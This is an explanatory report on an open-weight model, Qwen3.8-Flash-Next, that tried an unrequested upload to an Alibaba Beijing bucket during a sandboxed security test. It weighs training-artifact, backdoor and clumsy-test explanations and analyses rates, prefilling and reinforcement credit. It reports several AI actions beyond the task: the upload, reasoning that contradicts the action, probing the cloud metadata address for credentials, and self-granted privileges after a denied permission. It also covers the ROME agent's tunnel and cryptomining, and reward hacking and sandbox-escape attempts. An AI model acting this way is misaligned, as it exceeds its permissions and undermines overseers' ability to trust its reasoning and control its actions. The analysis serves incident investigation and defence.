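# Training artifact or planted backdoor: explaining Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's attempted upload to Beijing

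## What did the model do, and what are the rival explanations?

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is an open-weight AI model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba released in August 2026. Anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and run it on their own machines. On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere reported that the model had tried to upload a short piece of placeholder text to a storage address on Alibaba's cloud service in Beijing. This happened during a security test, which did not require any uploads. The test machine had no internet connection, so no data left it.

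Hardly anyone disputes that the model attempted the upload, but people have disagreed about why. Some suspected corporate espionage. Many AI researchers thought the behavior was more likely an accidental result of the model's training.

### Cohere, Alibaba and the model

AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) points out that Cohere competes with open-weight models such as Alibaba's Qwen family, since it sells its own AI models to businesses and governments as a provider of "sovereign AI". Much of Cohere's pitch is about who can see a customer's data. About six weeks before the Qwen report, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) described a service meant to limit that access. Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a prompt sits in memory as readable text while a model processes it. Cohere said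 that its service also protects prompts during processing, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read what customers send.

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next is a preview of Qwen4, the design that Alibaba plans to use for its next generation of models. According to the chipmaker NVIDIA, the main model has 125 billion parameters, and a supplementary component called N-gram embeddings, which represents short sequences of text, has a further 51 billion. The model uses only about 6 billion parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) because it has a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only a few of its many specialised sub-networks run at a time. It therefore needs little computation for its size, and a company can host it on a workstation with four high-end graphics cards instead of in a data centre.

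NVIDIA lists coding agents, document processing and work with software tools among the model's intended uses. An agent is a model set up to act as well as to write text. The model issues a tool call, such as a command to list a folder or fetch a web page, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result. An agent that writes a strange web address in a command may therefore contact that address, while a chatbot would only display it.

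According to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), the model appeared on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, on 24 August 2026, and by late October it had more than three million downloads and many modified versions there.

Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, the post that started the affair, describes why companies host models themselves. A company that uses a closed model sends its code and documents to someone else's cloud and has to trust the vendor. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware seems to avoid this because, in the post's paraphrase of the common belief, "our data can't leave the building". Chinese models have gained the most from that belief because they are both capable and cheap. They accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026.

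The belief is sound for a model that only answers questions. As Cornelißen notes, a model with no command line and no network access cannot upload anything. The belief is less sound for agents, because an agent runs commands on the company's machines and over its internet connection, with whatever permissions the company has given it. Hosting the model locally means that prompts are no longer routinely sent to the vendor, but only the machine and network settings can stop a command from sending data out.

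### The run of 23 October

Cohere had been testing the model on CTI-REALM, Microsoft's set of security analyst tasks for AI agents. The run in question took place on Friday 23 October 2026. The model's defensive task was to write a rule to detect a malicious script that someone downloads with curl and then executes.

Curl is a standard command-line program for moving files to and from web addresses. Attackers like it because many machines already have it. A typical attack uses curl to download a script into a temporary folder, then runs the script. A detection rule describes that pattern precisely enough for security software to find it in a machine's activity logs. The rule has to match the whole pattern because developers routinely download files with curl.

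Cohere ran the model in a sandbox, an isolated test machine with no route to the outside. Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, and Cornelißen give the same sequence of events, both relying on Cohere. The model first listed the contents of the temporary folder instead of writing the rule. It then checked which file-transfer programs the machine had and read its DNS settings, which determine where a computer looks up the numerical address for a name such as a website's.

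None of these steps is remarkable, since an engineer getting to know an unfamiliar machine might take all of them, and so might an intruder. They also relate somewhat to the task, because the malicious script in the exercise would land in the temporary folder and curl is one of the programs the model would have found.

The model's next command, the one that made the news, used curl to send a PUT request, the web's standard instruction for storing something at a given address. The address was for a storage bucket, a named store for files, on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. Moments earlier, the model had written in its reasoning text (what a model writes before it answers or acts) that it would make no tool calls. The upload failed; in Cohere's words, "the request died at the container wall". Constantin adds that the model checked whether the upload had worked.

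Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, describes the contents of the attempted upload as a fixed test string, and notes that the command did not include the folder listing or DNS information that the model had just gathered. The upload contained no documents or code. Some early descriptions make it sound more significant. Cohere's summary describes the model pushing "a diagnostic file" towards Beijing, which could easily suggest a report on the machine.

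Even with an open connection, this particular command would have given away no company secrets, though it would have revealed to the cloud provider that a machine at a certain internet address had made the request. We can infer less about the command's purpose, because a thief might first send a meaningless string to test the connection, just as a programmer would.

Cohere reported such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls in its tests. When it gave the model the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule.

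Cohere published its post on Monday 26 October. Within hours, AI developers on the social network X were attacking both the experiment and the company's motives. By that evening Cohere had also released on Hugging Face the trace of the run (the record of the prompt, the reasoning text and the tool calls), the numerical codes for the tokens involved, and a script for trying to reproduce the behaviour. The trace let outsiders read the command, but Cornelißen notes that Cohere published only one trace and that it stops before the result of the upload command. Cohere's account is the only public evidence of what happened next, including the sandbox's refusal. Alibaba had not commented by 27 October.

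### What people were afraid of

The early alarm was much more about espionage, meaning data leaving a company, than about sabotage. Cohere's post established this focus by opening with the belief that self-hosted data stays inside a company, then presenting the upload as a reason to doubt it. Franzen's headline used the phrase "phone home", an old expression for software that quietly contacts its maker.

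A sabotaged coding model might insert a security flaw into the programs it writes or give bad answers on certain subjects. It would need no internet connection or storage bucket to do this, so a sealed sandbox would not stop it. Espionage of the kind people had in mind requires information worth taking, a way to send it out, and someone to receive it. The run of 23 October did not fully meet any of these conditions. The upload held only a test string, the sandbox had no way out, and Cohere had not established who, if anyone, controlled the bucket. Franzen wrote on the first day that the report did not demonstrate that Alibaba had received customer secrets or that the Chinese government had directed the behaviour.

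That is a good reason not to call the event espionage, but it does not explain why a model working on a detection rule would write a command containing a Beijing storage address.

### Three explanations

Cohere's post left open whether the attempted upload was a leftover from training or something deliberate. Critics of the post suggested a third explanation, that the model was making a poor attempt at the task it had been given.

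**A training artifact** is behaviour left over from training that nobody intended. Developers teach agents partly by having them practise in training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model earns a reward for success. Suppose that Alibaba ran these environments on its own cloud, and that files regularly went in and out of storage buckets there. The model would then have seen or issued many upload commands containing Alibaba addresses, and might occasionally produce one where it made no sense. Franzen reports that Cohere acknowledged this kind of origin, in examples involving training environments or third-party tools. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, also favoured this explanation, writing "I'm guessing it's a training artifact".

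The developer Eugene Cheah, whom Franzen also quotes, made the same point with a hypothetical. He asked whether a future Cohere model that had learned from Cohere's own training environment, and wrote code pointing back to it, would deserve the same suspicion for that alone. Presumably it would not. A company's own addresses are the ones most likely to turn up in its model's training by accident, so the Alibaba address is weaker evidence of a plot than it first appears. But this explanation rests on a guess about how Alibaba trained the model, which Alibaba had not disclosed.

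**A planted backdoor** is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately trained into a model, usually set off by a trigger such as a phrase, a date or a type of task. That person could in principle be acting for Alibaba, or be a lone employee or an outsider who tampered with the training data. If this explanation is right, the upload would be part of a mechanism for signalling or moving data out, and the harmless test string would be a first check that the route works. Cornelißen judges that there is no evidence that the behaviour was built in deliberately. Cohere did not claim to have any, and said only that it could not tell which of its two possibilities was true.

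Several security practitioners suggested that the model was making **a clumsy attempt to test the detection rule**. People who write such rules often stage a harmless version of the attack to see whether the rule catches it. One practitioner, posting on X as "developing valhalla", argued that a harmless trial gives the analyst a baseline, and called the affair "a nothingburger". Another, known as Kostas, suggested that the model might have simulated the activity to look at the resulting logs. Kostas thought this unnecessary and potentially unsafe, but not necessarily malicious.

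This would explain why the model used curl, and why it checked the temporary folder and the available programs beforehand. But as Franzen observes, the model's actions didn't match what the rule was supposed to catch, which was a download followed by the execution of the downloaded file. The model attempted an upload and executed nothing, so even a perfectly working rule would not have triggered. An analyst running a test would then have read the logs, but the published trace ends too early to show whether the model did.

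A test also doesn't require an address in Beijing, since the model could have used a made-up domain or the sandbox itself. A training artifact would explain the address fairly well, because a model that needs an address for a trial command may fall back on one it met often in training. Both innocent explanations can therefore be true of the same command, with the test explaining the use of curl and the training artifact explaining the destination. A planted backdoor would instead mean that somebody chose the destination.

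## What did Cohere's follow-up tests measure?

Cohere reported that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next showed the behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000 in ordinary testing. In some of the follow-up tests, the model wrote a suspicious address about a quarter of the time. Cohere's researchers had already written the beginning of a network command for the model in those tests, so the higher figures don't measure how often it would start one by itself.

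### How rare was the behaviour?

Constantin reports that Cohere used the lower figure to estimate how often a large service would see such calls. If its agents took 10 million turns a week, there could be "up to 100" of them, or one per 100,000 turns. Cohere wrote "up to" because this rate is a ceiling. If the true rate were one in a million, the same service would see about ten a week. Even at the ceiling rate, a small company whose agents take 10,000 turns a week would see one such call every ten weeks on average.

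The projection assumes that the service's work resembles Cohere's tests. Le Recul's *Qwen a tenté un envoi vers Pékin pendant un test de sécurité* (2026), an article from a French site that reviews AI products, describes the rate as covering all of Cohere's evaluations, but the attempted upload occurred in a security task about curl. An agent that works in a terminal all day has many more reasons to write a curl command than one that summarises contracts, so an average over a mixture of tests may not fit either agent.

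A bigger problem is that the news reports repeat the rate but omit how many upload attempts Cohere saw and exactly how many calls it examined. They describe one attempt, and Cohere released one trace, so Cohere may well have seen only one.

One sighting says very little about a rate. Suppose that Cohere had examined exactly 100,000 calls and seen one upload. The obvious estimate is one in 100,000, but luck plays a large part in whether a rare event turns up at all. Statisticians usually handle this with the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of seeing no events, one event, two events and so on when rare events occur independently at a steady average rate. If the average number of events per 100,000 calls is λ, then:

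- the probability of seeing none is e^(−λ)
- the probability of seeing exactly one is λe^(−λ)

For a single sighting, the 95 percent interval for λ runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. If the true average were 0.03, a test of this size would produce at least one upload only about one time in 40; if it were 5.6, the test would produce one upload or none about as rarely. Averages between these limits are reasonably compatible with one sighting.

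That is a rate of between one call in 4 million turns and one in 18,000. The service with 10 million turns a week could average between three and 560 such calls a week.

Cohere's figure of "up to 100" is therefore a safe upper limit only if the company examined far more than 100,000 calls. If it saw only one upload, the phrase "fewer than one" implies that it made more than 100,000 calls, but it would have needed about 560,000 to bring the top of the interval down to one in 100,000. It may have made that many, but the phrase doesn't show how far above 100,000 the total was.

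Cohere's rate is also subject to a selection effect, which tends to make estimates too high. Cohere calculated the rate because it had seen the behaviour. Other companies may have run the same model through many calls, seen nothing odd, and had no reason to publish a rate of zero.

### Why the clean re-run settles so little

The model's correct answer to the repeated prompt is not evidence of either a random glitch or a concealed backdoor. At a rate of one in 100,000, a single repeat would almost certainly not reproduce the upload attempt, whatever the cause. Cohere would have needed about 300,000 further calls to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it again.

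This prompt could be much more likely than average to bring out the behaviour, since it is about curl and gives the model a terminal. But one re-run can hardly test that either, because even if the prompt led to an upload half the time, a second run would have a 50% chance of being clean.

The re-run rules out the possibility that the prompt's wording triggers the upload every time, which is how a crude planted backdoor might work. A re-run without an upload is still consistent with a training artifact, or with a backdoor that activates only occasionally or in response to something other than the prompt. Models normally generate text partly at random, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge early and lead to quite different actions.

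### Starting the command for the model

Waiting for a behaviour this rare to recur is slow and expensive, so Cohere used a shortcut called prefilling, in which researchers supply the beginning of a model's output and let the model continue it. This works because a language model produces text one token at a time, predicting each token from everything that comes before it.

If a researcher prefills an answer with "The capital of France is", the model will almost certainly continue with "Paris". This shows that the model has learned the name of the capital, but not how often it would bring up France in a conversation about something else.

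Cohere hoped to find out what had triggered the upload. According to Cornelißen, it gave the model the start of the trace from the original run, followed by an unfinished command in Bash, a common command language on Linux. The model completed the line hundreds of times at each step.

In 23 to 36 percent of these completions, the model wrote 169.254.169.254, an internal address that a cloud server can contact for information about itself. As Constantin explains, servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds also fetch their temporary access keys from it. Those keys can open a company's stored files and other services, so an intruder who gets into a cloud machine will often try this address early. Cohere interpreted the completions as attempts to get credentials, although its sandbox had no live keys.

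A security team could reasonably worry about a request to this address, but the address alone does not establish what information the model was requesting. The same service also supplies harmless details such as a machine's name and region, and the rest of the web address determines which information it returns. The address appears constantly in cloud documentation and security training material. It has no special link to Alibaba, whose cloud uses a different internal address for this purpose, so it would be an odd choice if the model were reproducing data from Alibaba's own machines. It looks more like something the model learned from general writing about cloud computing.

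Cohere then added the flag that tells curl to save a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 to 92 percent, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist of suspicious destinations rose from 0.5 to 23 percent. The most common watchlist host was an Alibaba file proxy, a server that fetches files from elsewhere and passes them on.

The jump from 0.5 to 23 percent is a 46-fold increase, but most of it doesn't reflect a greater preference for suspicious servers. A curl command with a save flag needs an address to download from, so nearly any competent completion will include one. Completions with addresses became 23 times as common, which by itself would raise the number of watchlist hosts about 23-fold.

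We can separate the two effects by looking only at the completions that contained an address. If all the watchlist hosts were among them, they made up about one in eight before Cohere added the flag (0.5 out of 4 percent) and one in four afterwards (23 out of 92 percent). This doubling is uncertain, because 0.5 percent of a few hundred completions is only a few cases. Still, when the model had to supply an address, it chose a watchlist host about a quarter of the time.

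The two sets of results seem inconsistent. In one, the model wrote the internal cloud address in at least 23 percent of completions, but in the other, only 4 percent contained a web address before Cohere added the flag. Either the tests began from different text or Cohere did not count the internal address as a web address.

The original command was an upload, but the save flag is used for downloads. The flag test therefore measured which source the model would use when it had to download a file. Downloading through an Alibaba proxy could be a security problem, since the server could return a malicious file, but it is not an attempt to send a company's data to Beijing.

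Another of Cohere's tests did not involve the internet. The model tried to create a RAM disk (temporary storage in a machine's memory), which requires administrator rights that it did not have. When permission was denied, Constantin writes, the model used a Linux feature to give itself those rights inside a private part of the system. Such rights normally apply only within that area, though attackers sometimes use them as a first step towards wider control. The test shows that the model will look for a way around a denied permission, which is relevant to anyone who runs it as an agent, but it has no bearing on why an Alibaba address appeared in the upload.

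### What Cohere released

The trace that Cohere released is the best evidence about the original run. According to Le Recul's reading of it, the test string was "PROBE_PAYLOAD_ABC123" and the storage bucket was named "sanmaohe". Le Recul also found that the command would have displayed the server's response code, but that the trace ends before any code appears.

With the token codes in the release, other researchers can restart the model from exactly the same point. A copy of the visible text might not be enough, because software can split the same characters into tokens in more than one way, and the text also contains markers that separate the model's reasoning from its commands.

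According to Cornelißen, the reproduction script only has the model continue text, starting just before the web address. It executes nothing. By that point the text already contains the start of a network command, so the model only has to choose a destination. Running the script can therefore reproduce the last step of the original event, but not the earlier and stranger one, in which a model that was supposed to write a detection rule began an upload instead.

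The released results include 64 addresses that the model generated. An Alibaba Cloud host was the most frequent destination, but Cornelißen also found Amazon and Microsoft hosts, as well as placeholders, the dummy addresses that programmers write when the real one doesn't matter. A model filling a gap with addresses it remembers would be expected to produce this mixture. A backdoor planted to deliver data to one place would more likely produce the same address repeatedly, at least if the prefilled text contained its trigger. Without the trigger, the model might guess addresses as it ordinarily would, and the mixture would not be evidence for or against a backdoor.

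Outsiders can check the prefilling results because the model's parameters are public, though the hardware needed is expensive. Checking the rate of one in 100,000 would require a count of all the calls Cohere examined, including the uneventful ones, which this release does not provide.

### Did prefilling steer the model?

Critics objected that prefilling, or giving the model half of a network command to complete, pushes it towards using the network. Cohere replied that the model had originally attempted the upload without such help. Le Recul accepts this and rejects the claim that the discovery came from a rigged test, because the model made the attempt in a normal run and Cohere began prefilling only afterwards.

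Cohere's reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the company manufactured the incident, but it doesn't make the percentages a valid measure of risk. Franzen makes the same distinction, writing that the follow-up tests measured responses to deliberate cues and so cannot establish how often the model would attempt such connections on its own.

It helps to split the event in two. The chance of an unrequested upload to Alibaba is the chance that the model starts an unrequested upload, multiplied by the chance that it then picks an Alibaba address:

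P(upload to Alibaba) = P(starts an upload) × P(Alibaba address, given that it has started one)

The rate from ordinary testing estimates the left-hand side. Prefilling can help estimate the last term, because testers supply the start of the command and record what follows, but it can't help estimate the middle term.

Suppose that the model starts an unrequested upload to Alibaba once in every 100,000 calls, and that it picks an Alibaba address for a quarter of its unrequested uploads. (Both numbers are only for illustration, especially since the save-flag test involved downloads.) The model would then start four unrequested uploads in every 100,000 calls, and three of them would go somewhere other than Alibaba. The Beijing upload would be one instance of a wider tendency to send test strings to memorized addresses. It would be much more suspicious if nearly every unrequested upload went to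 Alibaba. Counting unrequested uploads to all destinations in ordinary runs would help distinguish these two cases.

### How do other models compare?

These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, because any capable model given the same half-finished command might write the internal cloud address a third of the time. Franzen noted on the day of the announcement that Cohere had published no equivalent results for Meta's or OpenAI's open-weight models, other Chinese families such as DeepSeek and Kimi, or its own models. This is a serious gap, and Cohere could have filled at least part of it by running the same script on its own models.

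Zenity, an AI agent security company, has since repeated the prefilling approach across 93,000 command completions with varied prompts. The Alibaba address appeared in 253 of 31,000 completions (about 0.8 percent) from Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller relative of Flash-Next, and in none from two models of the earlier Qwen3.6 generation. Cohere reported 23 percent for its whole watchlist. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and the counting differ, but the gap is a reason not to treat any prefilling percentage as a fixed property of a model. The difference between generations suggests that something that changed between Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8 introduced the behavior.

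In a broader test, the blog int8 made four models complete a curl address 100,000 times each. Qwen3.5-9B named Alibaba Cloud 13 times as often as GLM-4-9B did. GLM-4-9B's developer is also Chinese but has no cloud service of its own, so the habit does not seem to be common to Chinese models in general. But Qwen also named OpenAI's servers about as often as Alibaba's, and Alibaba presumably did not plant those addresses. The two American models mostly wrote a standard placeholder address.

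The int8 results are also relevant to Cohere's talk of a credential grab. In that comparison, 226 completions contained the internal cloud address, but only four of those also included a request for access credentials. The proportion may not hold for Flash-Next, which is newer and much larger than Qwen3.5-9B, but it shows that the full address is needed to tell whether a request was for credentials.

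Like Cohere, Zenity and int8 supplied the start of the command, so their results cannot show how often a model makes such requests unasked. Records of ordinary runs are better evidence of that. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, searched its records and found requests to an Alibaba proxy from three Qwen3.8 models but none from the Qwen3.7 generation. Le Recul treats this as a related behaviour rather than a repeat of Cohere's finding, which is fair because the models in Vals AI's records were trying to fetch pages, not upload files.

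## How could ordinary training teach a model to upload files to its maker's cloud?

If a change in training between Qwen3.7 and Qwen3.8 gave the models a habit of contacting Alibaba's servers, Alibaba may not have intended it. Developers train agents by rewarding whole runs of behaviour, and a successful run can include many actions that didn't help it succeed.

### How agents practise

Сизов (2026) compares training environments to flight simulators in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report on the affair. A company such as Alibaba puts its model through thousands of these environments.

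Many of these environments are programming tasks. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes a kind in which the agent reads a project's code, runs commands and tests, and edits the code to fix a reported problem.

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by an Alibaba-affiliated team about an agent called ROME, describes how this works on a large scale. Each task comes with written instructions, a recipe for setting up the machine and automatic tests. After each attempt, the system gives the whole attempt a single number as its reward, adjusts the model's parameters to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely, and has the updated model make more attempts. It can run tens of thousands of environments at once, far more than people could watch.

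The reward is a single number, but an attempt may involve dozens of commands, and the number doesn't show which of them helped. Researchers call the problem of working this out "credit assignment".

### How a useless action earns credit

One popular way of turning rewards into changes in a model is group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which the Chinese AI company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. (A "policy" is a model's way of choosing what to do next.) The model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

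advantage = (the attempt's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Training makes the actions in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every action in the attempt shares the same advantage, so the command that fixed the bug gets no more credit than a pointless one issued a minute earlier.

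As a made-up example, suppose a model attempts a coding task eight times, earning 1 if the code passes the tests and 0 if it fails, and four attempts succeed. The mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1.

Now suppose the model also uploaded a file to cloud storage in four of the eight attempts. The uploads didn't affect the test results, but three of those four attempts happened to succeed.

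| | Successes (+1 each) | Failures (−1 each) | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts with an upload | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Attempts without an upload | 1 | 3 | −2 |

Uploading gets a net score of +2, although it didn't help with the task. After this round of training, the model will be slightly more likely to upload a file during similar work.

The result depends on the uploads being unevenly split between successes and failures. If four uploads fall at random among these eight attempts, they split evenly about half the time, and the credit cancels out. In about a quarter of cases more of them fall among the successes, and in another quarter more fall among the failures. Over thousands of tasks, these random effects largely cancel out. A habit could still spread by luck, as a trait with no effect on survival sometimes spreads through a small animal population, but luck alone doesn't spread habits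 reliably.

Training reinforces a useless action more steadily if that action tends to accompany useful ones. For example, the model might end its work by running a script that tests the code and then saves a copy to cloud storage. Attempts that go badly wrong would never reach the script, so most uploads would occur in successful attempts. Training would therefore keep strengthening the uploads on one task after another.

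Uploading files might also have been part of the training tasks, if the training environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, as Сизов suggests. An action that earned rewards in training would then look sinister in a test that didn't call for it.

This explanation works only if the model issued the upload commands itself, or at least saw them. If the surrounding software saves the results after each attempt, the model gets no practice at uploading. *Let It Flow*, for instance, describes how the software that manages ROME's sandboxes can itself transfer files and collect logs. An agent training in that system would have less reason to upload its own work, although individual tasks could still require it.

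### Learning from text and recorded runs

A model can also learn to upload files without being rewarded for it. Before an agent is trained with rewards, it is trained to predict huge amounts of text, including a lot of code. ROME's developers selected about a million software projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and gathered examples of command-line work from developer forums. Such material contains many upload commands, as does cloud documentation, and an Alibaba model may well have been trained on a lot of Alibaba's documentation.

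A model could learn from text such as documentation what an Alibaba storage address looks like and how to upload something to it. This would also account for the mixture of hosts in Cohere's prefilling results. It explains less well why the model started an upload, because people who write documentation generally explain what an upload is for, and nothing in Cohere's task called for one.

Recorded agent runs are a more promising source of this behavior. Developers often train a new model to predict each step that a stronger model took. The ROME team used about 300 billion tokens of such recordings, which it made by running models including Anthropic's Claude and a large Qwen coding model in simulated settings. A model trained this way also learns any detours in the recordings, such as pausing to check that a storage connection works.

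The team found that a "non-negligible fraction" of its expert demonstrations passed their tests despite containing errors, and warned that these demonstrations could reinforce incorrect behaviour. It also collected records of tool use from internal development and testing systems. A company's own addresses could easily appear in such records, though the paper's description of them doesn't mention any storage addresses.

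These explanations are more plausible because the upload was rare. A model could occasionally produce, by chance, a command that appeared in its training but was never rewarded. If Alibaba's environments had rewarded uploads on many tasks, the behaviour might have been much more common, at least on similar tasks.

### What makes a training environment "messy"?

Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026), which summarises TechCrunch's report, says researchers attribute the attempted upload to messy training environments. An engineer building an environment might simply leave a real storage address in a settings file, or forget to delete a script that checks whether uploads work. An agent exploring the machine would find the address or script and might use it.

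The test string in Cohere's trace, which starts with the word "PROBE", would fit a forgotten script rather well, though nobody has found one.

Rewards can also be unreliable. *Let It Flow* describes tests that break easily, vague instructions and incomplete checks, any of which can reward a bad attempt or penalise a good one. The model may then learn to exploit weaknesses in the tests instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model that has to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests so that anything passes.

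A stray upload is a different problem because it doesn't help the model earn the reward. It persists because the reward doesn't penalize it. To discourage uploads, the developer would have to anticipate them and subtract points for each one. If two of the four uploads in the earlier eight attempts had occurred in successes and two in failures, uploading would have a net score of zero without a penalty. Subtracting 0.2 points per upload would lower the net score to about −0.8, and the model would learn to avoid uploading.

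Developers can also throw out bad recordings before a model learns from them. The ROME team filtered its recordings in four stages. The first removed malformed commands, the second used another AI model to judge whether a run addressed the problem, and the third checked that the solution worked. A competent run with one harmless upload could pass all three. In the fourth, human experts looked at safety as well as quality, but they inspected only a sample.

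### What Cohere has seen in its own models

Cohere couldn't tell whether the upload was left over from training. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Cohere's post, nobody else outside the lab that trained the model can tell either.

Ivan Zhang, a co-founder of Cohere, told TechCrunch that the company had seen its own models pick up strange habits in training simulators, and that "it's really hard to assign intention or motivation". He said Cohere had found reward hacks in its models' traces, and that some models had become "really creative" in trying to break out of their sandboxes.

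These remarks deserve some weight because Cohere raised the alarm and competes with Alibaba. If Cohere's models behave oddly without anyone having planned it, an odd command from an Alibaba model is not by itself evidence of a plan. But Zhang gave no details of the incidents, and breaking out of a sandbox to earn a reward is more purposeful than sending a placeholder to a storage bucket. Zhang's experience makes accidental misbehaviour in general more plausible, but it does not show that a model would accidentally learn to upload files to its maker.

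### The ROME incidents

The closest documented precedent happened on Alibaba's own cloud. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the servers that were training ROME. The traffic included attempts to reach machines on the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining.

At first the team suspected an intruder or a badly configured network, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with attempts in which the agent was using tools and running code. The team also found in the logs that the agent had issued the commands that caused the traffic.

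In the most serious case, the agent opened a connection that could have let an outside machine past the firewall. It also diverted some of the team's graphics processors to mining cryptocurrency. The prompts contained no instructions to do either, and the tasks didn't require it.

If the team's diagnosis is right, an agent can start using the network during ordinary training in ways that nobody requested or planted. The case is especially relevant because ROME is built on an earlier Qwen model. It also suggests that training sandboxes are not always sealed. The software running ROME's environments was designed to restrict each sandbox's network access, but the traffic still got far enough for the cloud provider's firewall to detect it.

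Still, ROME's behaviour differed from Flash-Next's. ROME connected to an outside address, and the paper does not describe it sending test strings to an Alibaba storage bucket. Its developers called the incidents "instrumental side effects" of the agent's use of tools, meaning roughly that the agent acquired access and computing power as a means to something else, which is much more complex than a habit copied from a stray script. The account also doesn't identify which rewards, if any, strengthened the behaviour, so it doesn't show that shared credit of the kind in the worked example was responsible.

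ROME's developers treated the incidents as a fault to correct. For later training, they built tasks with hidden security pitfalls, along with example runs in which the agent avoided them. The paper came out about eight months before Alibaba released Flash-Next, but a different team wrote it, and it doesn't show what precautions the Qwen team took.

Trained agents have also reportedly strayed during tests. According to Bot Mutiny, the Indian government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said that agents from several providers had reached live systems at Indian organisations during testing and had read personal data and confidential business records. CERT-In named neither the providers nor the organisations. This is further evidence that agents can reach real systems during tests, but outsiders can't judge whether habits from training caused this without knowing what the testers had told the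 agents to do.

### What has Alibaba disclosed?

Alibaba has published a lot about how it designed Flash-Next, but much less about what it trained the model on. The Qwen team's technical report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), is mostly about the model's internal structure and the efficiency and stability of its training. It gives some very specific details, such as the 8,000 steps and roughly 200 billion tokens used in one late phase of training on text.

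The report also mentions post-training, the stage in which developers normally use imitation and rewards to turn a text predictor into an assistant or agent. But its outline lists no section on post-training methods or training environments.

The training-artifact account therefore lacks evidence for a key step. Nobody outside Alibaba has shown that the company's environments wrote to the bucket in Cohere's trace, or that the bucket's name appears anywhere in the training data. ROME's training servers were on Alibaba Cloud, and it would be natural for the Qwen team to use its own company's cloud too, but it is a guess that their training involved this particular bucket.

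The bucket's name may not have been in the training data. Bot Mutiny reports that one initial sceptic who went through Cohere's traces thought they were strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious web addresses. A model that has seen many Alibaba storage addresses could produce a new one by combining the usual format with a made-up name. The upload could then be a training artifact even if Alibaba searched all its environments for the name and found nothing.

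Outside researchers could test this mechanism by training an open-weight model in environments that save files to a bucket they own, then giving it unrelated tasks and counting how often it tries to upload something there. *FlashNext-RL* adapts open-source tools to make this kind of training practical on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. A positive result would show that ordinary training can produce such a habit, though not that Alibaba's training did.

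Someone would have to examine Alibaba's training environments and recorded runs, and establish who owned the bucket, to find out what happened in training. Alibaba is in the best position to do that, but according to Cornelißen, it had not answered early questions from VentureBeat and The Register.

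## Did the model hide what it was about to do?

Just before attempting the upload, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next wrote that no tool call was needed. An accident of training could explain why the model produced an Alibaba storage address, but it doesn't explain that statement.

A language model can contradict itself in this way without hiding anything, though a person who did so would probably be lying. The model's reasoning text may have little control over its actions, or the model may have lost track of the conversation. One trace can't show which of these happened, but experiments on a smaller Qwen3.8 model suggest that such a model can contact an Alibaba address without having settled on it in advance.

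### What did the reasoning text say?

Le Recul gives the fullest description of the trace. The reasoning text ended with the conclusion that the right reply was a short acknowledgement with no tool call. In the same turn, the model issued the commands that inspected the machine and attempted the upload.

Other accounts make the contradiction sound stronger. In Cohere's summary, the reasoning explicitly stated that the model would use no tools, which sounds more like a promise than a judgement about the right reply. AsiaOne, whose headline says the model acted "secretly", reports that the reasoning indicated it "would not do such a thing" as send data to Beijing. But in Le Recul's description, the model ruled out all tool calls without specifically denying that it would upload anything. Listing a folder therefore contradicted its reasoning as much as the upload did.

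A short acknowledgement is a strange reply to a request for a detection rule. It would make more sense later in a conversation, perhaps after the user had thanked the model for the finished rule. The reasoning text referred to an earlier exchange that never took place. Le Recul reports that Cohere saw this fault in about 1 percent of Qwen3.8's first replies, but could not link it to the upload.

It is also unclear whether the model saw any output between its four commands, because "in the same turn" could cover several rounds of commands and output. If it wrote all four at once, it attempted the upload before learning what was in the folder or whether curl was installed. That would look more like following a memorised sequence of steps than adapting to an unfamiliar machine, as an intruder would.

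### How can a model write one thing and do another?

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next writes reasoning text between special markers by default, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware. The reply or tool call follows. The software running an agent doesn't normally check whether the tool calls match the reasoning.

The same network writes the reasoning and the tool call that follows it. The reasoning influences the tool call, but so do the prompt and the habits the model learned in training. Writing "no tool call" should make a command less likely, but it doesn't block one. Cohere found this run among a very large number of calls, and a search that large will turn up some very unlikely continuations.

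If the model deliberately concealed the upload, it already intended to make it when it wrote its reasoning text, and it wrote something misleading to hide that. Contradictions between its reasoning and its actions should then be more common when an overseer would object to the action. The model's internal activity should also show some sign of the upload before the command appears.

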